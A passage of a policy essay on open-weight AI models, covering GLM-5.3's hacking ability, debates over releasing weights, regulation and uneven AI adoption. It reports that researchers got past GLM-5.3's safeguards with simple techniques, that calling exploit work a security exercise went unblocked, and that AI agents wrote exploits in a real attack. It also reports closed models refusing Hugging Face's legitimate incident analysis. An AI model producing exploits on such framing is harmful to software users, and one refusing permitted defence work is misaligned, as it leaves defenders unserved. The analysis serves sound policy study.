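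Z.ai used the delay to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, which included filters for risky requests, monitoring, and training to refuse malicious tasks. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing a model's weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

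Z.ai's delay probably mattered more as a precedent than as protection. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this lasting restriction with Z.ai's temporary one.

The safeguards offered little protection even to begin with. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got around them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but CAISI had found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2.

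Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and Lambert, who is much less worried about open-weight models, agrees that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 crossed that threshold. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the open-weight equivalent took less than five months. Lee and Barry's figure for GLM-5.3 is longer, at six to seven months. GLM-5.3 may be closer to Mythos Preview at writing exploits than at the other skills in Lee and Barry's index. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54 per cent on ExploitBench, and CAISI had measured 57 per cent for Mythos Preview, though the two organisations ran the test separately.

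### Epoch AI's test on Firefox

GLM-5.3 can also attack software during the patch gap, before a published fix reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave it security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

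This attack was more complete than the one in Anthropic's earlier study, where Mythos Preview targeted only the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. But GLM-5.3 also had more time, and the full cost was much higher than $1,000. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the target. A criminal group would face some of the same costs before its first attack, but could then reuse the setup.

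The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, previously unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The six successes were therefore not independent, and a single repair may have stopped several of the attacks. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed even though the researchers spent about $100,000 on them. They think a more capable open-weight model might succeed.

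No company that hosted GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked any of this work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, and an attacker could make the same claim. The researchers recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and move them more quickly from test versions to the public release. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which still leaves an attacker several days to use an exploit that took less than two days to build.

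### How much a head start is worth

A simple model shows why a few months can make a large difference. Suppose that defenders get a new closed model on its first day, find every flaw that it can find, and have all the fixes ready that same day. Owners then install the fixes at a steady rate, so the same fraction of the remaining exposed systems becomes safe each month. After *t* months, the share still exposed is

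exp(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the average time an owner takes to install a fix. If *T* is 3 months, about 28 per cent of the remaining systems become safe each month. If *T* is 6 months, about 15 per cent do.

The table shows the share of systems still exposed when an open-weight model catches up. The 10-month and 4-month lags are the longest and shortest in AISI's estimates. The last two rows allow two months for finding the flaws and writing the fixes, instead of assuming that fixes are ready on the first day.

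| | 10-month lag | 4-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| *T* = 3 months, fixes ready at once | 4% | 26% |
| *T* = 6 months, fixes ready at once | 19% | 51% |
| *T* = 3 months, fixes ready after 2 months | 7% | 51% |
| *T* = 6 months, fixes ready after 2 months | 26% | 72% |

These values of *T* are illustrative, but the pattern would be similar with others. With a 4-month lag, a two-month wait for fixes leaves half the systems exposed, as does doubling *T* from 3 months to 6. Defenders have little influence over the lag, but they can shorten the wait, and owners can install fixes sooner.

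The model also gives a rough estimate of the benefit of Z.ai's delay. If *T* is 3 months and fixes were ready from the start, adding half a month to a 4-month lag reduces the exposed share from 26 to 22 per cent. That gain is worth a two-week wait, but it is small compared with what faster patching could achieve.

Early access is the least realistic of the assumptions. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. A small software maker outside the programme couldn't use the model to check its own code, so its customers' preparation time may not have started. Defenders will also miss some flaws, which will stay exposed however long open-weight models take to catch up.

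A single value of *T* also hides the owners who need the most help. Suppose half of all systems belong to quick owners with a *T* of 1 month, and half to slow owners, such as hospitals, with a *T* of 12 months. Then 37 per cent of systems are still exposed after 4 months, and 22 per cent after 10 months. Nearly all of these belong to the slow owners, so even a long lag would leave many hospitals unprepared.

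The lag gives no protection against flaws that become public after a capable open-weight model is available. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from an investment firm, describes an attack on print-management software that began on 31 August. One person directed a few hundred AI agents, which ran on a cheap open-weight model and wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days. The campaign compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. Even if *T* were 3 months and a fix had been available from the first day, 96 per cent of systems would still have been exposed after four days.

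## Does releasing weights make society less safe on balance?

Publishing a capable model's weights gives the model to attackers, but also to researchers, businesses and defenders who never had early access to anything as good. Whether this makes society less safe depends on what each group could already do.

### Comparing a release with what already exists

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it. The first is to describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The next two are to establish how much of this harm happens without open-weight models and how well existing defences work. The fourth is to look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm. For example, a model that writes convincing scam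 emails may add little if spam filters catch them whoever wrote them. The last two steps are to consider how easily defenders could adapt and to state the assumptions behind the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to seven studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six could still be right, but on their own they didn't show that open weights had increased the risk.

The researchers also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual deepfakes, because people could adapt open-weight image generators to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop, where no company could stop them. They judged it to be low for finding security flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open-weight model for this.

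The first conclusion has held up, but the second is out of date. British officials attribute the low cost of this autumn's AI-assisted attacks partly to open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that their conclusion assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

A made-up example shows how a release could help or harm. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 break-ins a year and 10 per cent, or 100, succeed. A new open-weight model makes attacks cheaper, so attempts rise to 1,500. If defenders use the same model to cut the success rate to 6 per cent, there are 90 successful break-ins, and society is slightly safer. If they cut it only to 8 per cent, there are 120. The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. If well-run companies cut their rate to 4 per cent while schools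 stay at 10, the companies suffer fewer break-ins than before and the schools suffer 50 per cent more.

The answer also depends on what the assessor compares the release with. OpenAI's gpt-oss added little biological risk partly because rival open-weight models were already about as good. Without those models, it might have added a lot. Comparing each model only with its latest rival can hide how risk gradually builds up over successive releases.

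Most evaluations still don't make such comparisons systematically, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). It recommends the most intensive testing for releases that surpass the best closed models, which makes sense because attackers would have no substitute for such releases.

### Why so many companies defend open weights

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer to the best American models than many people in Silicon Valley had expected, and there were reports that US officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models. More than 200 companies and other organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, then signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging the government not to restrict these models.

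The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, and can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, so relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they point to open-source software, which runs much of the internet and can be checked for flaws by anyone.

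The comparison with open-source software only partly works. A programmer who finds a flaw in open-source code can usually see the faulty lines and correct them, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. A corrected program also protects the people who install it, whereas criminals can keep using their old copy of a model after a safer version is released.

Other benefits of open weights are easier to establish. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company. Researchers can study a model's internals. They can also repeat an experiment years later, which is harder with closed models because developers regularly retire them. Most of the research on whether safeguards survive tampering needed open weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing access to Chinese models would be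 a "big problem for doing research" (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)).

Open weights also spread power, because a few companies no longer decide what every model may say or do. But Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to do little to reduce concentration in the chip and computing industries, and people without access to expensive hardware still can't run the largest models.

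In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that restrictions mostly deprive defenders of AI tools. He reasons that attackers can already use open-weight models, which are only a few months behind closed ones, and have good reason to avoid closed models because their developers watch for misuse. He also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI, partly because they have far more people and computing power, and partly because skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation by older methods, so AI adds less to what they can do.

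Saxe concedes that stronger American open-weight models would help some attackers. But he worries more that businesses in democracies will come to depend on Chinese models, which increasingly run commands on companies' servers. A hidden flaw or instruction in such a model could affect all of these businesses at once. This is a reasonable fear, though Saxe gives no evidence that a Chinese developer has planted such a flaw or instruction.

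Many of the letter's signatories would profit from wider use of open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Hugging Face distributes the models. OpenAI's interests are more mixed, since it sells access to closed models but also publishes gpt-oss. Two days before the letter's date, Axios reported that OpenAI was joining Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI also said Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for testing models. Masnick (2026), a critic of restrictions, notes that OpenAI and Google signed the letter only after their absence had become news.

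### Hugging Face's defence

An incident shortly before the letter illustrated its argument about defenders. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face staff first asked leading closed models to help analyse the records of the attack. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2* quotes the company's explanation that this required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and that the safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers, which also avoided sending sensitive data to an outside company.

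Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that a company under attack needs tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said. He added that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI called that overstated, according to The Next Web. He said that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, and that the industry shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities.

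The incident is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders, but it doesn't show that the most capable models should be public. Hugging Face needed a model that would read attack code without refusing, and OpenAI or Anthropic could offer one to security staff whose identity they had checked. They would have to check in advance, because a company under attack can't wait for approval. GLM-5.2 was also good enough for the job despite being months behind the best closed models. Hugging Face had the engineers and hardware to run it at short notice, which few schools or hospitals have.

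### The argument for holding back

Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement for Anthropic, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. His main worry about open weights is that a developer can't monitor them, reliably add safeguards to them or take them back. He also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and on distillation, mainly because he fears that authoritarian governments will use powerful AI for war and repression.

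Amodei agrees with the letter about competition and customers' control, but he doubts that wide access to capable models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within hours and send the fix to every customer, but people facing a new virus need a vaccine, which takes time to develop, test, manufacture and deliver. In the Covid-19 pandemic, almost 11 months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first approval of a vaccine tested in a large trial, which was exceptionally fast. If a model helped someone make a dangerous virus, defenders with the same model could still respond far too late.

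It is still unclear how likely this is. Kapoor and colleagues cited two early studies in which language models gave would-be attackers little useful information beyond what they could find on the internet. Those models were much weaker than today's, but an attacker still needs materials and laboratory skill. Society can also defend itself at later stages, for example by having companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are buying. Even so, a small chance of a pandemic could outweigh large everyday benefits, so biology seems a better reason for caution than hacking.

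In hacking, the case for caution depends largely on how slowly many organisations respond. Saxe sensibly wants defenders to use AI to fix exposed administrator pages, old software and missing login checks, but organisations have known about such weaknesses for years and still have them. Half the victims of August's attack on print-management software were schools.

The evidence dilemma applies here too, because a developer can't withdraw weights once they are released. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 policy report from the Centre for Future Generations, warns against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. But that reasoning could justify delaying almost any technology, so it needs some specific evidence of danger to support it.

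Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells closed models and has released no open-weight ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. Amodei replies that he opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese models, although a ban would protect Anthropic from competition. He would also exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, from testing. But Masnick argues that Anthropic's conditions would remove what makes open-weight models useful.

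Anthropic itself used a marginal-risk argument when the US government restricted its models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered it to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't practically separate users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. It also objected that other models, including GPT-5.5, had the same capability, according to The Next Web, which compares this argument with the letter's. The department had withdrawn the order by early July, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a bulletin from a Shenzhen trade office.

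Anthropic could switch its models off while it argued with the government and switch them back on afterwards, but Z.ai could not have done that with GLM-5.2.

### What would settle the disagreement

The two sides disagree partly about how much more attackers could do with a new model than with the tools they already have. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. In the autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights. He expected attacks to grow faster than they already were, but not to jump suddenly. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable, had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed.

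Lambert reconsidered this claim on 30 October, after the disclosures and break-ins of Black October. He largely stood by it but was nervous about it and stressed that he isn't a security expert. He expected an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry manages software, and decided that "fine" might be the wrong word for that. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability but not disaster. His newsletter company had signed the July letter.

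The release of GLM-5.3's weights is a poor test of what would have happened if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights were public, Mozilla and other selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview for months and had found thousands of flaws. If Mythos Preview had leaked on its first day, attackers would have had it before defenders fixed most of those flaws. The calm that Lambert saw in September may show that the head start worked, which would be an argument for withholding weights.

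The second disagreement is about how fast defenders adapt, and both sides can point to real cases. Mozilla fixed more than a year's worth of security bugs in a month, while many schools couldn't install a fix in four days. Saxe and the letter's signatories are mostly thinking of organisations like Mozilla, and Papadatos of organisations like those schools.

They also disagree about whether one country's restraint matters when others keep releasing models. Saxe thinks stopping the spread of these capabilities would take a degree of cooperation that the United States and China have failed to achieve on Taiwan, Iran and climate change. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and wants the United States to develop safer ones of its own. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global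 to be effective, but thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because they would endanger it too.

Withholding a model's weights matters most when the model is more capable than those already public. The best closed American models have been roughly four to seven months ahead of open-weight ones in hacking, and publishing their weights would have given up that lead. If an American company published a model about as capable as GLM-5.3, attackers would gain little and businesses would have an alternative to Chinese models. Hedlin's proposal is therefore compatible with much of Amodei's caution, as long as the new American models aren't much more capable than what is already public.

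| Disagreement | What would count against release | What would count against restriction |
|---|---|---|
| How much attackers gain | Total losses rise well above the earlier trend, and investigators trace much of the rise to open-weight models | Losses stay near the earlier trend for a year or more after capable releases |
| How fast defenders adapt | Attackers keep breaking in through flaws that already have fixes | Schools and hospitals start using open-weight models to find and fix flaws within days |
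| Whether one country's restraint matters | Open-weight models stay many months behind when the leading developers hold back | Open-weight models match new closed ones within weeks |

The lag of several months supports restraint by the leading developers. The evidence on how much attackers gain is less clear, because nobody has shown how many of this autumn's AI-assisted attacks criminals would have carried out anyway. A biological attack that relied on an open-weight model would be powerful evidence against release, but it would come too late to be useful. Assessments of biological risk will therefore have to rely mostly on pre-release tests and studies of how much models help novices.

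### Options between full release and none

A developer can give defenders access before publishing a model's weights, as Z.ai briefly did with GLM-5.3. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, give defenders early access to closed models. A developer choosing who gets access may favour its large customers over a small hospital. In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun dictating which organisations could use the latest models, although a White House official said it doesn't approve companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). A government could give hospitals priority, but it could also favour its political allies.

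The Centre for Future Generations proposes tiered access, in which a developer opens a model further as evidence accumulates that it is safe. A developer might publish the weights of a low-risk model, let approved researchers examine a riskier one, and keep the most dangerous on its own servers. The researchers would probably have to work on the developer's computers, since approved outsiders have leaked weights before.

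Hosted fine-tuning lets customers adapt a model without getting its weights. The customer supplies training examples, and the developer trains a customised copy and runs it on its own servers. The developer can monitor the copy's use and shut it down. But the customer has to hand over its data and accept the developer's prices and limits, so it loses much of the privacy and independence that make open weights attractive. Kapoor and colleagues also note that customers can sometimes train away safeguards even with a closed model.

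### What the law requires

American federal law doesn't require developers to test a model before publishing its weights. In June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order on the security of AI models, and in August the White House showed companies a framework for testing models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the framework is voluntary and covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though officials may add American open-weight models if they become capable enough. Leaving out open-weight models is odd, because developers can withdraw a closed model after release but can't withdraw published weights.

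California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish a safety framework. The law makes no exception for open weights.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the United States had not banned these models by mid-October. Instead, the government limited official purchases and supported American alternatives, while companies tried to block distillation. Stricter rules would face practical and legal obstacles. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once weights are published, export controls work only at certain chokepoints. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) points out that it is also unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution. If they do,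 a court might strike down a rule requiring developers to get a licence before publishing them.

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some paperwork, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, even if the weights are public. The Act doesn't forbid publishing weights, but developers that do so will find it hard to report incidents involving copies they can't monitor.

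China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights but has allowed it. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) suggests that the releases win China goodwill and help startups attract investment and staff. He doubts that officials fear dissidents using AI models, because the government already monitors the internet closely. But he thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests could lead them to restrict releases.

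On 16 October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover running models overseas if they contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' access to Chinese models through online services (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). Days later, an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for publishing models and licensing them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November despite the proposal.

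## Does uneven adoption of AI change who can compete?

Chinese open-weight models worry security officials, but they also offer businesses in poorer countries a capable model at a low price. Whether those businesses benefit matters for the last of Tsipursky's four claims, that uneven adoption strains competitiveness. The claim has four steps. Some people and firms have better access to AI than others. Those with better access use it more, using it makes them more productive, and higher productivity wins them market share or raises their country's income. The evidence is fairly good for the first two steps and mixed for the third, while the fourth rests mostly on forecasts.

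### Access to the models

In most countries, anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use a basic chatbot for free, although OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer theirs in China or Russia. A typical subscription for better service costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is roughly a fifth or more of average income in the countries the World Bank classes as low-income.

Some models aren't available to everyone who can pay for them. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and in June 2026 a US government order led it to switch off two models for all its customers. A foreign firm that depends on an American closed model therefore takes on political as well as commercial risk.

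### Who uses AI

Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that over half the population used AI in some countries, but probably under 10 per cent did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Microsoft's estimates for the second quarter of 2026 update that range. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) gives the figures for the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Thailand, Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*, gives South Korea's, and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives the other recent figures.

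| Share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI | Mid-2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | about 17% | 24.7% |
| Thailand | about 9% | 13.4% |
| Global North (richer countries) | 22.9% | 28.8% |
| Global South (poorer countries) | 13.1% | 16.2% |
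| World | 15.1% | 18.8% |

AI adoption is above 50 per cent only in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, though Norway, Ireland and France are close. Adoption in Thailand is no longer below 10 per cent, and the same is probably true of other parts of Asia. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* still puts most of sub-Saharan Africa below 10 per cent, but it relies on figures from 2025.

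AI use grew by roughly a quarter in both the North and the South in about a year. People in the North were about 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use AI at the start of that period and about 1.78 times as likely at the end. Microsoft says the gap is widening, which is true in percentage points (from 9.8 to 12.6), but it would be fairer to say that the South is keeping pace from a lower base than that it is falling behind.

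The United States came 21st, although American companies make most of the leading closed models. A country evidently doesn't need a high share of users to lead in making AI. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* adds that use varies a lot within the country.

### How Microsoft counts users

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe Microsoft's "AI user share" measure in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. Microsoft starts with Windows users who have agreed to send it diagnostic data and calculates what share of them visit AI sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, ignoring people with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month. It multiplies this share by an estimate of how many people have a computer or tablet, then adds an estimate for phones based on how the country's web traffic divides between phones and computers.

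If 30 per cent of a country's Windows users visit AI sites and half the population has a computer, then 15 per cent of the population uses AI on computers. If phones there carry 1.2 times as much web traffic as computers, Microsoft assumes that 18 per cent use AI on phones. It adds the two figures, subtracts 2.7 points (15 per cent of 18 per cent) for people who do both, and reports 30.3 per cent.

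Several of these steps can mislead. Where few users share their data, as in parts of Europe, Microsoft blends the country's figure with the world average, which hides real differences. The formula for computer ownership has a floor of 10 per cent, so it may produce too high a figure for countries where hardly anyone has a computer. People may split their AI use between phones and computers differently from their browsing. Misra and colleagues warn that data are limited for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. Someone who uses an open-weight model on an employer's own server probably visits none of the listed sites, so the measure is likely to miss some of the use that matters most to the argument about cheap models.

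A Bank of Korea survey gives some idea of the possible error in Microsoft's figures. Of 16,342 workers questioned in August and September 2026, 66.5 per cent said they used generative AI at work, up from 51.8 per cent in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *AI adoption rises among South Korean workers but productivity gains are limited* (2026). About 70 per cent of working-age Koreans have jobs, so the survey implies that some 47 per cent of the age group use AI at work. Microsoft's figure from a few months earlier was lower, at 40.6 per cent, even though it covered use for any purpose. Either Microsoft misses some users or AI users were more likely to answer the survey. Both sources put Korea well ahead of the United States, where the figure comparable to the survey's 66.5 per cent is 43 per cent (송, *한국, AI 업무활용률 ‘최고’… 66.5%로 美 43% 등 앞서*, 2026).

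Measures of how much people use AI show a far wider gap. According to the World Bank, ChatGPT received 50 times as many visits per internet user from high-income countries as from low-income ones in May 2025, partly because people in different places prefer different chatbots. Liu, Huang and Wang (2025) estimated in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* that 24 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 per cent in low-income ones. Middle-income countries do much better than low-income ones. They account for more than 40 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Grouping India and Burundi together as the "Global South" hides how far behind the poorest countries are.

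### Why use differs

Much of the gap comes from things people need before they can use any chatbot. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) describes them.

| Share of people | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| With electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| With internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| With basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Who use AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

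In the North, 39 per cent of people with digital skills used AI. If the same had been true in the South, its share of users would have been 18.9 per cent instead of 15.4 per cent. By this rough estimate, about 70 per cent of the gap between North and South comes from missing skills, connections and electricity, and the rest from lower use among people who could already use AI.

Misra and colleagues found that interest in AI is high among people who are online. In Zambia, 12 per cent of the population used AI in mid-2025, but 34 per cent of internet users did. In Pakistan, the figures were 10 and 33 per cent. Across the 15 countries with the least internet access, 23 per cent of internet users used AI, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere. These figures are uncertain because dividing by a small number of internet users magnifies any error. People who are online in a poor country also tend to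 be richer and better educated than people who are offline.

Language also matters. According to *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), countries whose languages are common in AI training data adopted generative AI at about twice the rate of others. Many of those countries are also rich, so language can't explain the whole gap. Japan and South Korea are better evidence, because use there jumped without a sudden change in wealth. On a standard knowledge test, GPT-3.5 scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, while GPT-4o scored only 9 points lower. Microsoft thinks such improvements drove much of the growth, though government programmes and a craze for AI-generated images may have contributed.

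Education makes less difference to who uses generative AI than it did to who used the internet. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) compared AI use in 2025 with internet use in the year when about the same share of people used the internet. The gap between people with high and low education was proportionally smaller for AI in 13 of 16 European countries. The median reduction was 28 percentage points, but only 10 or 11 in comparisons that adjusted for rising education levels in Europe.

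### Large and small firms

Firms show the same pattern as countries. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 55 per cent of large firms used AI in 2025, compared with 17 per cent of firms with 10 to 49 employees. A year earlier the figures were 41 and 11 per cent. The gap grew from 30 to 38 percentage points, although use grew proportionally faster among small firms.

Large firms can spread the cost of setting up AI over more employees. If connecting a model to a company's records and training staff costs $50,000, that is $25 per employee for a firm of 2,000 and $2,500 for a firm of 20. A small firm can skip this setup and buy a few subscriptions, which would still count as using AI in most surveys. Adoption figures therefore probably understate the difference in how deeply large and small firms use AI.

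### Does using AI make people more productive?

Studies inside firms often find that AI brings sizeable gains on particular tasks. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents who had it resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. In randomised trials with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer, those who got an AI coding tool completed 26 per cent more tasks, though the true figure could plausibly be between 6 and 46 per cent.

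Other experiments found losses. In a study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those who used GPT-4 worked faster and better on suitable tasks. On a problem chosen to be beyond the model, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than colleagues without it. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had saved them time. METR's follow-up, published in early 2026, pointed towards a speed-up, but METR couldn't measure it well because many programmers by then held back tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. All these studies used models far weaker than today's.

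AI's effect on competition depends partly on who gains most from it. In the customer-support study, the least experienced agents improved by about 30 per cent and the best hardly improved at all, so AI narrowed the gap between them. In an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, an AI adviser widened the gap. It made no difference on average, but it raised the performance of the stronger businesses by about 15 per cent and lowered that of the weaker ones by about 8 per cent. The support agents got suggestions for the problem they were handling, while the Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. AI may do more to help people catch up when someone has already set it up for their job than when they need good judgement to use it.

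Estimated gains for whole firms are smaller. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank studied more than 12,000 European firms and estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4 per cent on average. Medium-sized and large firms got most of the benefit, and firms that also spent on training and software gained more. But in a 2026 survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, more than 80 per cent said AI had not affected their firm's productivity in the past three years. They expected it to add 1.4 per cent over the next three.

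### Why the gains hardly show in national statistics

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is close to the average since the 1940s and at the low end of the range for the past two years. In South Korea, where two-thirds of workers now use AI, the Bank of Korea found that the productivity gains from it were still limited.

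Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose AI helps with tasks that take up 20 per cent of working time, half of workers use it for those tasks, and it saves them a quarter of the time they spend on them. The saving across the economy is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 2.5 per cent of working time. Spread over five years, that is half a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of other things that change productivity.

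Workers also have to turn the time they save into output. Someone who finishes a report early may take a longer break, or wait for a manager who works no faster than before. Programmers uploaded code changes to GitHub, a site for sharing code, 78 per cent more often in early 2026 than a year before, but people still have to review the code and find a use for it. Some benefits, such as a better answer from a free chatbot, barely enter the statistics.

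New technology can lower measured productivity at first, because firms pay staff to reorganise work long before the reorganisation produces anything. American factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but the big gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the motors. AI may follow the same course. But we could also see low productivity now if the gains were never going to come, so we can't tell from this comparison whether to expect them.

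Forecasts of AI's economic effect differ widely. In 2023 Goldman Sachs suggested that generative AI could raise world output by 7 per cent over ten years. A year later, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent in total over a similar period. He assumed that firms would profitably use AI for 4.6 per cent of tasks, by value, and save 14.4 per cent of the cost of each. Today's models can do much more than those he considered, but doubling both assumptions would quadruple the gain to about 2.6 per cent, which would still be modest for a decade.

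### How cheap open-weight models could narrow the gap

Any company with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, and competition between these hosts keeps prices low. In AISI's hacking tests, for example, DeepSeek's open-weight model did some tasks at less than a fortieth of the cost of Claude Opus 4.5. A firm that can accept a model several months behind the best closed ones may therefore save most of what it spends on AI.

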